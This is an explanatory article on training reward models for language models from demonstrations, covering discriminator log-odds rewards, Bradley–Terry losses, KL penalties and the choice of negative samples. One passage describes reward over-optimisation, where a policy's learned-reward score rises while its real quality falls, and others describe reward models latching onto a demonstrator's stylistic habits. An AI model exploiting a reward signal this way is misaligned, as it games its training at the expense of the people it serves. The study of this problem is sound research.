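# Learning reward models for language models from demonstrations without preference labels

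## What is a reward model, and what do demonstrations offer in place of preference labels?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which is higher for responses that people would judge better. Developers use it in place of human judges because training a language model requires far more judgements than people can give. They usually train it on preference labels, each of which records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A smaller line of research instead uses demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses that a human expert or a stronger model wrote as examples of good behaviour. The network is trained to score these responses above the language model's own responses to the same prompts.

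### The usual training sequence

The demonstration method reuses most of the standard method, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They began with a pretrained model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of internet text. Such a model continues text fluently but does not necessarily do what a user asks. They therefore hired about 40 contractors to write good responses, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to raise the probability of each token in the demonstrated responses. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ averaged over the demonstrations, where the policy $\pi$ is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

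Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the policy on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation made high-scoring responses more likely.

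Labellers preferred the SFT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully built prompt, and preferred the final model's outputs to both. Demonstrations alone therefore produced part of the improvement. It is harder to tell whether the rest came from the comparisons or from having a reward model to train against, because both were introduced at the same stage.

### From comparisons to scores

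A comparison yields a winner and no number. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies the link. It gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ and lets the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one response scores 2 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the higher-scored response wins with a probability of about 0.82. If the scores are equal, each response wins with a probability of one half. The formula follows from a simple model of a judge that *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) takes from the economics of choice. The judge perceives each response's score plus a random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and picks the response with the higher perceived score.

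Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded verdicts probable. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. With the scores above, the loss is about 0.20 if the labeller chose the response that scores 2, and about 1.70 if the labeller chose the other one. Training widens the gap gently when the verdict agrees with the scores and pushes hard against it when the verdict disagrees.

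The fit depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues set this arbitrary constant by shifting the scores so that their labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, an early and modest use of demonstrations as a reference point for a reward.

Some preferences are inconsistent with any set of scores. Zeng and colleagues construct an example with three judges, each of whom ranks three answers consistently, but whose majority prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The example doesn't show how often real labellers form such cycles, but labellers do often disagree. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

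### Optimising against the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model needs no further training. In best-of-N, one samples N responses from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and there developers usually add a brake, the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the penalty charges the policy for its divergence from a fixed starting model, the reference policy, which is usually the SFT model. The policy then maximises

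$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

and the exact solution is a reweighting of the reference policy, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy gives just two responses, equally often, with scores 2 and 0.5. At $\beta = 3$ the optimal policy gives the higher-scored one 62% of the time, at $\beta = 1$ 82%, and at $\beta = 0.5$ 95%.

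Besides keeping the model recognisable, the KL penalty holds the policy's outputs near the kinds of response the reward model saw in training, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) notes. The reward model's scores are less reliable further from those responses. Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score under the learned reward keeps rising while its real quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using a large reward model in place of human judges. The large model labelled pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels and then optimised a policy against them. The policy's score under the large model rose at first and later fell. Best-of-N sampling produced the same pattern, because it also moves away from the starting policy. Its KL divergence from that policy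 is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL under natural logarithms) at N = 16 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. In the reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty had no more effect than early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

How far a language model can safely be optimised against a reward model depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 nats. The derivation assumes that the qualities of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the experiments used a 70-billion-parameter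 reward model in place of human labellers, so the constants may not carry over to human labels. The formula also does not account for the demonstrations that developers already have from the SFT stage.

### The demonstration as the winner

Those demonstrations contain a kind of preference, since someone who writes a careful answer has passed over worse ones. To extract it, one can sample a response to a demonstration's prompt from the policy, then treat the demonstration as the winner and the sampled response as the negative sample. The Bradley–Terry loss then applies unchanged, with the demonstration as $y_w$ and the sampled response as $y_l$.

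Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. In a preference dataset, a labeller compares a courteous suggestion with a curt one ("say you were busy") and marks the courteous one as better. Under the demonstration rule, nobody compares the two replies. The rule treats the courteous reply as better because an expert wrote it, and would do so even if the model's own reply were excellent.

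The same idea also works without the pairing. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) train a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes demonstrations from the policy's outputs. If it assigns a response the probability $D$ of being a demonstration, the reward is the log-odds $\log D - \log(1-D)$. For an ideal classifier, this equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of writing that response divided by the policy's.

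A common measure of a classifier like this is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn demonstration scores above a randomly drawn model output, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If three demonstrations score 2, 1 and 0.3, and three outputs score 0.5, 0 and −1, the demonstration scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A high AUC shows that the classifier can tell demonstrations from model outputs, but best-of-N and reinforcement learning need it to rank the policy's own outputs by quality.

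But SFT already uses the demonstrations, so why take the detour through a reward? SFT never looks at what the model itself writes. It raises the probability of the given texts and leaves behind no explicit score for any other text, whereas a reward model can grade a response that nobody demonstrated. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, suggest as a hypothesis that the standard sequence beats SFT for two reasons: the reward model generalises, and the policy learns from its own outputs. Neither of these strictly requires human comparisons, and that is the best reason to think that demonstrations might do the job. (Whether they also save money depends on prices that researchers dispute.)

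Advocates of learning reward models from demonstrations also argue on theoretical grounds that a model that merely copies will at some point make a small error, reach a context that no demonstration covers, and err again, so its worst-case loss grows with the square of the text's length. Zeng and colleagues repeat this argument in their tutorial, but they also cite a newer proof that the guarantee does not worsen with length if training minimises the SFT loss exactly. Nobody can promise exact minimisation for a neural network, but the proof means that the quadratic bound does not settle the case against copying.

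### Where the idea comes from

Learning a reward from demonstrations is an older idea than language models. Inverse reinforcement learning takes someone's behaviour and finds a reward that the behaviour maximises. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described the whole set of rewards that fit a given behaviour. The set is large and always includes a reward of zero everywhere. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm can still yield a policy that performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward.

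Ho and Ermon made the procedure adversarial in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). A discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, while the learner shifts towards actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Strictly speaking, this is imitation without reward recovery, so *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not count it as full inverse reinforcement learning.

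Zeng and colleagues (2025) trace earlier work on text from adversarial training of text generators to inverse reinforcement learning on single tasks such as describing tables, writing programs and summarising. TextGAIL applied Ho and Ermon's adversarial method to language generation. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from 2024, pairs demonstrations with model outputs as described above but updates the policy directly, with no separate reward model. Researchers who keep a separate reward model differ on whether to retrain it. Sun and van der Schaar train it only once because they consider adversarial training unstable and computationally demanding, while Zeng and colleagues retrain it on the policy's newest outputs.

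### What the pairing takes for granted

Nobody checks the label the pairing rule assigns. The label is right only if the demonstrator writes better than the model on the quality the developer cares about and the two differ in little else.

An expert usually writes better than a raw pretrained model, but this becomes a less safe assumption as training improves the model. When Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned a small model on GPT-4's answers to prompts that tested harmlessness, it scored higher than GPT-4 on publicly available reward models, partly, it seems, because GPT-4 refused to answer some of the test prompts. If GPT-4's demonstrations were labeled as better than such a model's outputs, a good share of the labels would be wrong. Even a demonstrator who is better on 80 prompts out of 100 produces 20 wrong labels, and the data doesn't show which ones they are.

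A skilled demonstrator can also follow the wrong criterion. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when they gathered training data, then asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A reward learned from demonstrations written under the earlier instruction would presumably still put helpfulness first. If the criterion changes, a developer can ask labellers to compare the same pairs again under the new one, whereas demonstrations need rewriting.

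The hardest requirement to meet is that the two sources differ in little besides quality. In an ordinary preference dataset, both responses usually come from the same model, so the author's habits don't help predict which one won. In a demonstration dataset, the demonstrator wrote every winner and the model wrote every loser. Any trait that distinguishes the two authors, such as a favourite verb, a layout or a typical length, then predicts the label as well as quality does, and often more easily. Sun and van der Schaar warn that such traits can dominate what the reward model learns. They expect the problem to grow once SFT has brought the model's answers close to the demonstrator's in quality, because less of the remaining difference is then worth rewarding.

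## What does a model learn when it separates demonstrations from model outputs?

In the ideal case, the score the classifier gives a response depends only on how likely the demonstrator and the model each are to write it. Quality affects the score only insofar as it makes the demonstrator write some responses more often than the model does. Many of the strengths and weaknesses of rewards learned from demonstrations follow from this.

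### The score that minimises the loss

Fix a prompt. Let $\mu(y)$ be the probability that the demonstrator answers with $y$, and let $\pi(y)$ be the same probability for the policy that supplied the negative samples. The discriminator gives each response a number $D(y)$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$\ell(D) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\log D(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log(1-D(y))\big].$$

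The first term grows when a demonstration gets a low value, and the second grows when a model output gets a high one. If the classifier can give every response its own value, the loss splits into a separate problem for each response: choose $u$ to minimise $-\mu(y)\log u - \pi(y)\log(1-u)$. The slope of this curve is $-\mu/u + \pi/(1-u)$. It equals zero at a single point, which is the minimum because the curve is convex:

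$$D^*(y) = \frac{\mu(y)}{\mu(y)+\pi(y)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)} = \log\frac{\mu(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

The log-odds, or logit, is therefore the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. The argument dates from the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to fool a classifier. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a version of the proof that also shows the minimiser is unique, apart from differences on a set of measure zero. The loss above weights the two sources equally. Using four model outputs per demonstration would lower every logit by $\log 4$, or about 1.39, without changing the ranking.

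The Bradley–Terry loss leads to the same place. Suppose one repeatedly draws a demonstration from $\mu$ and a negative sample from $\pi$, and consider only the draws that produced the two responses A and B. A is the demonstration in some of them, with probability $\mu(A)\pi(B)$, and B is in the others, with probability $\mu(B)\pi(A)$. The share in which A counts as the winner is

$$\frac{\mu(A)\pi(B)}{\mu(A)\pi(B)+\mu(B)\pi(A)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mu(A)}{\pi(A)} - \log\frac{\mu(B)}{\pi(B)}\right),$$

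which is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\log(\mu/\pi)$ as the score. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, reach the slightly weaker conclusion that the best score orders responses by this ratio. The choice between a classifier and a pairwise loss may matter for how training behaves, but both aim at the same ranking.

People can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores fits such a cycle. If the three preferences are equally strong, as in a proof in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025), the score differences would have to be equal and sum to zero, so they would all be zero and show no preference. Demonstration pairs can't produce such a cycle because each label depends only on whether a response came from the demonstrations or the model, and the ratio of the two probability densities gives a score that fits every label. A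 Bradley–Terry model can therefore fit demonstration pairs perfectly even when the underlying human preferences have no consistent ranking.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with these probabilities:

| Response | Demonstrator $\mu$ | Model $\pi$ | $D^*$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | −1.61 |

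The demonstrator writes A three times as often as the model does, so A's logit is $\log 3$. They write B equally often, so B's logit is zero. The pairwise loss is consistent with these logits. A is the demonstration and C the negative sample in 30% of draws, and the reverse happens in 2%, so A is the demonstration in 15 of every 16 draws that pair the two. The difference between the logits of A and C is 2.71, and $\sigma(2.71)$ is also 15/16.

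Now let the policy train against the logit, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ that holds it near the same $\pi$. The solution for a KL-penalised policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi(y)\left(\frac{\mu(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ the two copies of $\pi$ cancel and the optimal policy is exactly $\mu$. Conversely, in work on image generators, *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) requires the penalised optimum to equal a target distribution and derives $\log(\mu/\pi)$ as the only reward that achieves this, up to an additive constant.

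At $\beta = 0.5$ the optimal policy is proportional to $\mu^2/\pi$, which gives 1.8, 0.3 and 0.02 before normalisation and about (0.85, 0.14, 0.01) after. This policy writes A more often than the demonstrator did. At $\beta = 2$ the optimal policy moves only part of the way to the demonstrator's distribution, to about (0.40, 0.34, 0.26).

Lowering $\beta$ below 1 pushes the policy beyond the demonstrator. If the ratio tracks quality, the policy could surpass the person or model it learned from, but if the ratio tracks the demonstrator's habits, the policy will exaggerate them. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, so a developer who lowers $\beta$ below 1 is assuming that the ratio tracks quality.

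The cancellation also requires the negatives to come from the reference policy. If SFT has already brought the reference policy to $\mu$ but the negatives came from the older $\pi$, a penalty of weight 1 again yields $\mu^2/\pi$, and the policy overshoots $\mu$ even though the weight looks safe.

### When the score agrees with a preference model

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to human comparisons recovers a utility $u(y)$, provided one exists, up to a constant for each prompt. The demonstration-derived logit equals that utility, again up to a constant, only if

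$$\mu(y) \propto \pi(y)\, e^{u(y)}.$$

For the logit to be $u$, the demonstrator has to write as the model would after perfect optimisation against $u$ with a KL penalty of weight 1. With a different weight $\beta$, the exponential factor becomes $e^{u/\beta}$ and the logit becomes $u/\beta$, which keeps the ranking but changes the scale.

This condition holds under a theory that Zeng and colleagues describe in their tutorial, in which a person maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from some default behaviour. When KL divergence measures the penalty, the person's behaviour has the form above, with the default in place of $\pi$. The same reward then explains both the person's comparisons and their demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues note one limitation, that the person must know every available option. Someone writing an email, for example, doesn't consider all possible emails.

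The default is a more serious problem. A human expert's demonstrations depart from the expert's own habits, and the condition holds only if those habits match the language model's. That is a reasonable approximation when the demonstrator is a related model with more training than the policy. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* comes close to this case in its summarisation experiment, which trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on demonstrations from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that other researchers had already trained on human comparisons. There is little reason to expect a human author to satisfy the condition.

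If the demonstrator chooses on utility alone, so that $\mu \propto e^{u}$, the logit is $u(y) - \log\pi(y)$ plus a constant. The second term lowers the score of responses that are common in the model's own output. For example, if the demonstrator still chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the model writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the logits are −0.29 for A, 1.10 for B and 0 for C. The demonstrator's favourite response, A, now has the lowest score.

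This score is correct as a training signal because the model overuses A. Reinforcement learning at $\beta = 1$ would reduce A's frequency from 80% to the demonstrator's 60%, where it would still be the most common answer. But the score is wrong as a measure of A's quality, and best-of-N would discard A whenever the sample contained either of the other answers. The logit describes how answer frequencies should change relative to the model that supplied the negatives. Best-of-N requires a ranking of answers by quality, which the logit provides only when the condition above holds at least approximately.

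*TAD* (2026) applies the logit reward to robot control. It notes that the reward is positive when $D > 1/2$ and measures similarity to the teacher, with no direct connection to whether the robot completes its task.

### Why the reward fades

Suppose the policy improves until it matches the demonstrator, and the developer refits the classifier on its new outputs. Then $\mu(y) = \pi(y)$ for every response, so $D^*$ is one half and the logit is zero everywhere. Response C is as poor as before, but its score has risen from −1.61 to 0 because the policy now produces it only as often as the demonstrator does. Wiliński and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that the signal weakens by construction as the policy approaches the demonstrations.

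This makes frozen and refitted rewards behave differently under the same KL penalty. A frozen reward goes on favouring A over C however far the policy has moved, which is why a low $\beta$ pushes the policy past the demonstrator. A refitted logit shrinks as the policy approaches $\mu$, while the penalty for leaving the reference policy grows. The two balance at

$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)^{1/(1+\beta)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(1+\beta)},$$

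a geometric compromise between the demonstrator and the reference policy. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the policy settles at (0.40, 0.34, 0.26), whereas the frozen reward took it all the way to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With an ideal classifier, then, refitting rules out overshooting at any $\beta$, at the price of stopping short whenever there is a penalty at all.

These results assume a classifier that can give each response its own value. Real classifiers can't, and some developers restrict them on purpose. Wiliński and colleagues' classifier receives only eight features of a response: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, five topic proportions, and length. It therefore estimates the ratio of the probabilities of these features, not of the full responses. Suppose the features can't distinguish B from C. The demonstrator writes one or the other 40% of the time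 and the model 80%, so both get a logit of $\log 0.5$, or −0.69. At $\beta = 1$ the policy's probabilities for A, B and C become (0.60, 0.15, 0.25). The policy matches the demonstrator on what the classifier can detect, but it keeps the model's original 3-to-5 split between B and C, although the demonstrator favours B by three to one.

The same restriction changes what a flat reward means. Wiliński and colleagues use logistic regression on the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 quantities in all. Call this list $v(y)$ and set all the weights to zero, so that $D = 1/2$ for every response. The gradient of the classifier's objective (the negative of the loss) with respect to the weights is then

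$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[v(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[v(y)]\Big).$$

If the averages agree, the classifier cannot improve by moving off zero, and the reward is flat. A policy can reach this state and still differ from the demonstrator in every respect that those 44 averages do not measure.

A flexible classifier on raw text never observes a ratio directly. Any particular page of text has a minute probability under both $\mu$ and $\pi$, and each demonstration usually appears in the data only once, so the classifier has to infer the ratio from patterns that recur across prompts. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* warns that it may separate the sources by irrelevant artefacts, which gives a low classification error but a useless estimate of the ratio.

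### The maximum-entropy route

Inverse reinforcement learning supplies a second derivation, which needs no classifier. It starts from an assumption about where demonstrations come from, namely that the demonstrator behaves like a KL-penalised optimiser of some unknown reward $r_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_\theta(y)}}{Z_\theta}, \qquad Z_\theta = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r_\theta(y')}.$$

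One then looks for the parameters that make the observed demonstrations most probable. The log-probability of a demonstration is $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r_\theta(y) - \log Z_\theta$, and its first term doesn't depend on $\theta$. Differentiating $\log Z_\theta$ gives $\sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)e^{r_\theta(y)}\nabla r_\theta(y)/Z_\theta$, which is the average of $\nabla r_\theta$ over samples from $\pi_\theta$. So the gradient of the likelihood is

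$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla r_\theta(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla r_\theta(y)\big].$$

The update raises the reward on demonstrations and lowers it on samples from the policy that is optimal for the current reward. $Z_\theta$ sums over every possible text and is infeasible to compute, but the gradient can be estimated from samples alone. The name comes from the case where the reward is a weighted sum of features. Zeng and colleagues note in their tutorial that fitting the weights is then the mathematical dual of finding the policies that match the demonstrations' average features and choosing the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one.

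If every response in the three-response example starts with a reward of zero, the optimal policy is the reference policy, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the gradient is (+0.4, 0, −0.4). Updates continue until $\pi_\theta = \mu$, which requires $r = \log(\mu/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant. This is the reward a classifier learns when its negatives come from the reference policy.

At the start of training, the classifier's gradient points in the same direction as the maximum-entropy gradient. With $r$ as the classifier's logit, its objective has the gradient $\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-D)\nabla r] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[D\,\nabla r]$, where $\mu$ is the distribution of demonstrations, $\pi$ is the distribution of model outputs, and $D$ is the predicted probability that an example is a demonstration. While $D$ is one half everywhere, this is half the maximum-entropy gradient. Later, the factors $1-D$ and $D$ shrink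 for examples the classifier already gets right, so harder examples get relatively more weight.

A classifier trained on reference outputs can reach its answer without any reinforcement learning, whereas the maximum-entropy method must train the policy further after every change of reward. The maximum-entropy method does, however, draw its negatives from the current policy, so they include kinds of response that the reference policy seldom writes. When it converges, its gradient goes to zero but its reward stays at $\log(\mu/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and can still be used to score responses. A refitted classifier's reward itself goes to zero at convergence.

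In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng and colleagues derive the maximum-entropy gradient, but their algorithm replaces it with a Bradley–Terry loss that pairs each demonstration with an output of the latest policy. They justify this by saying that both widen the gap between demonstrations and outputs. The two do push the reward in similar directions, but they have different minima. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss exactly gives the ratio of the demonstrator to the latest policy. If the algorithm were run as written, with exact minimisation in every round, it would therefore cycle. The first fitted reward would take the policy to the demonstrator $\mu$. The next reward would be flat, and the optimal policy for a flat reward is the reference policy, where training began.

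This problem only partly affects their experiments, because each round on the dialogue data continues from the previous round's policy and they report only two rounds. Self-play fine-tuning avoids it because it penalizes KL divergence from the previous round's policy, so a flat reward leaves the policy unchanged.

Both derivations assume one can average over $\mu$, but a developer has only a finite set of demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues bound the resulting error in the likelihood by $(C_r - C_p)\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $C_r$ is the largest possible reward, $C_p$ is the lowest log-probability that the reference policy gives any response, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. A paragraph can easily have a log-probability of −200. If $C_p$ is −200, the maximum reward is 10 and there are 10,000 demonstrations, the bound at 95% confidence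 is about 2.9 nats. The bound is loose, and it applies to a reward fixed in advance, which is an easier case than a reward fitted to the same demonstrations.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu et al., 2025) estimates the reward without a classifier or sampling. It proves that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning, an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, so a fine-tuned model already contains an implicit reward for every token. The paper recovers that reward by comparing the model with a baseline, and models trained on it with reinforcement learning beat the original SFT models on instruction-following benchmarks. Something like this should be possible because, if SFT reproduced $\mu$ exactly, $\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would be the ideal logit, already written as a sum of per-token terms. However, any error in SFT's copy of the demonstrator would carry over into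 the reward.

### Which function of D to use as the reward

The logit is one of several ways to turn $D$ into a reward. Every increasing function of $D$ ranks responses identically, so the choice makes no difference to best-of-N. Reinforcement learning weighs the reward against the KL penalty, and there the spacing between scores counts. With the three responses from before and a frozen classifier:

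| Reward | A | B | C | Range | Optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.10 | 0 | −1.61 | unbounded | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| $\log D$ | −0.29 | −0.69 | −1.79 | below 0 | (0.39, 0.39, 0.22) |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.18 | above 0 | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) |
| $D$ | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 to 1 | (0.28, 0.33, 0.39) |

The logit is the sum of the two rows below it. $\log D$ differs most between B and C, so it mostly discourages responses that the demonstrator would avoid. $-\log(1-D)$ differs most between A and B, so it mostly encourages responses typical of the demonstrator. With $-\log(1-D)$, the optimal policy is exactly the average of $\mu$ and $\pi$, because $\pi/(1-D^*) = \pi + \mu$. Only the logit makes the optimal policy match the demonstrator, and in this example no other choice of $\beta$ would make the remaining three do so.

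When the developer keeps refitting the classifier, each reward corresponds to a different measure of distance between the policy $\pi$ and the demonstrator $\mu$. The average logit over the policy's outputs is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$. SFT minimises the same divergence with its arguments reversed, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$, which Sun and van der Schaar use to explain why the two methods behave differently. SFT's loss is large when the policy gives a low probability to something the demonstrator wrote, so the policy spreads out to cover every demonstration. The logit reward penalises the policy for writing things the demonstrator wouldn't, so the policy tends to settle on a few kinds of response that the demonstrator favours.

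Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation uses the reward $-\log(1-D)$, when $D$ is the probability that the expert acted. The average of this reward is $\log 2 - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,m)$, where $m$ is the average of $\mu$ and $\pi$. Wiliński and colleagues prefer $\log D$, which has the same equilibrium when there is no KL penalty and the classifier is unrestricted. They caution that the usual argument for $\log D$, that it gives a generator stronger gradients early in training, doesn't carry over to language models. That argument concerns gradients that flow from the classifier into the generator, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning receives only a number.

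Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use $D$ itself. Since $4\mu\pi = (\mu+\pi)^2 - (\mu-\pi)^2$, the average of $D^*$ over the policy's outputs is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\mu(y)}{\mu(y)+\pi(y)} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_y \frac{(\mu(y)-\pi(y))^2}{\mu(y)+\pi(y)}.$$

The sum on the right is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are equal and 2 when they share no responses. Raising the average of $D^*$ therefore lowers the divergence. In the example, the divergence is 0.47 and the average of $D^*$ is 0.38, below its maximum of 0.5.

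The identity holds only if $D^*$ changes along with the policy. If the classifier is frozen, the average of $D$ is a weighted sum of the policy's probabilities, and a policy without a KL penalty would maximise it by writing A every time. Even with refitting, the match is approximate, because each policy update treats $D$ as a constant. The slope of the average with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $D^*(y)^2$, so an update that uses $D$ as its reward goes in a slightly different direction, although both stop changing the policy at $\pi = \mu$.

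Damani and colleagues benefit from using $D$ because they multiply it by a verifiable reward, which is 1 if a response passes a check such as a set of unit tests and 0 if it fails. The average reward is then the pass rate times the discriminator's average reward on the responses that pass. With the logit, that average is never positive. If it were −0.585, as in the example, a policy that passed half the time would average −0.29 and one that always passed would average −0.585, so the policy would do better by failing. Since $D$ is always positive, passing more often raises the average reward.

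This advantage applies only to the product. When the discriminator supplies the only reward, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the optimal policy, so the sign doesn't matter. The upper limit still matters, because policy updates rely on averages over a small number of sampled responses, and a single extreme score can dominate the average if the reward is unbounded. $D$ can't exceed 1, which keeps the variance of the updates down. Damani and colleagues compare $D$ with three alternatives. Two of them, $-\log(1-D)$ and $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$, are positive but have no upper limit, and the third, the logit, is unbounded in both directions.

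Because $D$ is bounded, it barely distinguishes between model outputs when the classifier easily separates them from demonstrations. If two outputs have $D = 0.01$ and $D = 0.001$, their logits differ by 2.3, as do their values of $\log D$, but their values of $D$ differ by only 0.009, which even a weak KL penalty would outweigh. A policy that starts far from the demonstrations would therefore get almost no guidance from $D$. Damani and colleagues reduce this risk by pausing the classifier's updates whenever its accuracy on the latest outputs reaches 80%.

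*TAD* limits the logit more softly, using label smoothing. It trains its classifier towards targets of 0.9 for the teacher and 0.1 for the student instead of 1 and 0. The optimal $D$ then always lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the logit between −2.20 and 2.20. In the three-response example, the logits would shrink from 1.10, 0 and −1.61 to 0.85, 0 and −1.19. The order stays the same, but the smoothed logit no longer equals $\log(\mu/\pi)$, so training with a KL penalty of weight 1 no longer makes the policy match the demonstrator exactly.

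## Which model outputs should serve as negative examples?

The ideal reward is $\log(\mu/\pi)$, where $\mu$ is the distribution of demonstrations and $\pi$ is the distribution of negative examples. The developer chooses $\pi$, so one set of demonstrations can produce several different rewards. Negative examples much worse than the demonstrations give a strong signal, but a classifier can recognise them by crude faults that the policy may no longer make. If they are close in quality to the demonstrations, the largest remaining difference may be the demonstrator's habits, and some negative examples may be as good as the demonstrations.

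### What each choice of negatives does to the score

The demonstrator in the earlier example writes responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ideal logits depend on the negatives as follows:

| Source of negative samples | Probabilities of A, B, C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.10 | 0 | −1.61 |
| SFT model | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.69 |
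| Current policy, once it matches the demonstrator | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replay buffer: half current policy, half initial model | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.41 | 0 | −1.10 |
| A weaker model | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.79 | 1.10 | −2.08 |

SFT moves the model most of the way to the demonstrator, which shrinks the gap between A and C from 2.71 to 0.88. When the initial model supplies the negatives, A is the demonstration in 15 of 16 pairs of A and C. With SFT negatives, A is the demonstration in only 12 of 17, so nearly a third of these labels favour C, which the demonstrator seldom writes. The best possible AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.57, and the best possible classifier's improvement over the loss of a coin flip falls from 0.25 to 0.02. Finding the same pattern therefore takes many more demonstrations.

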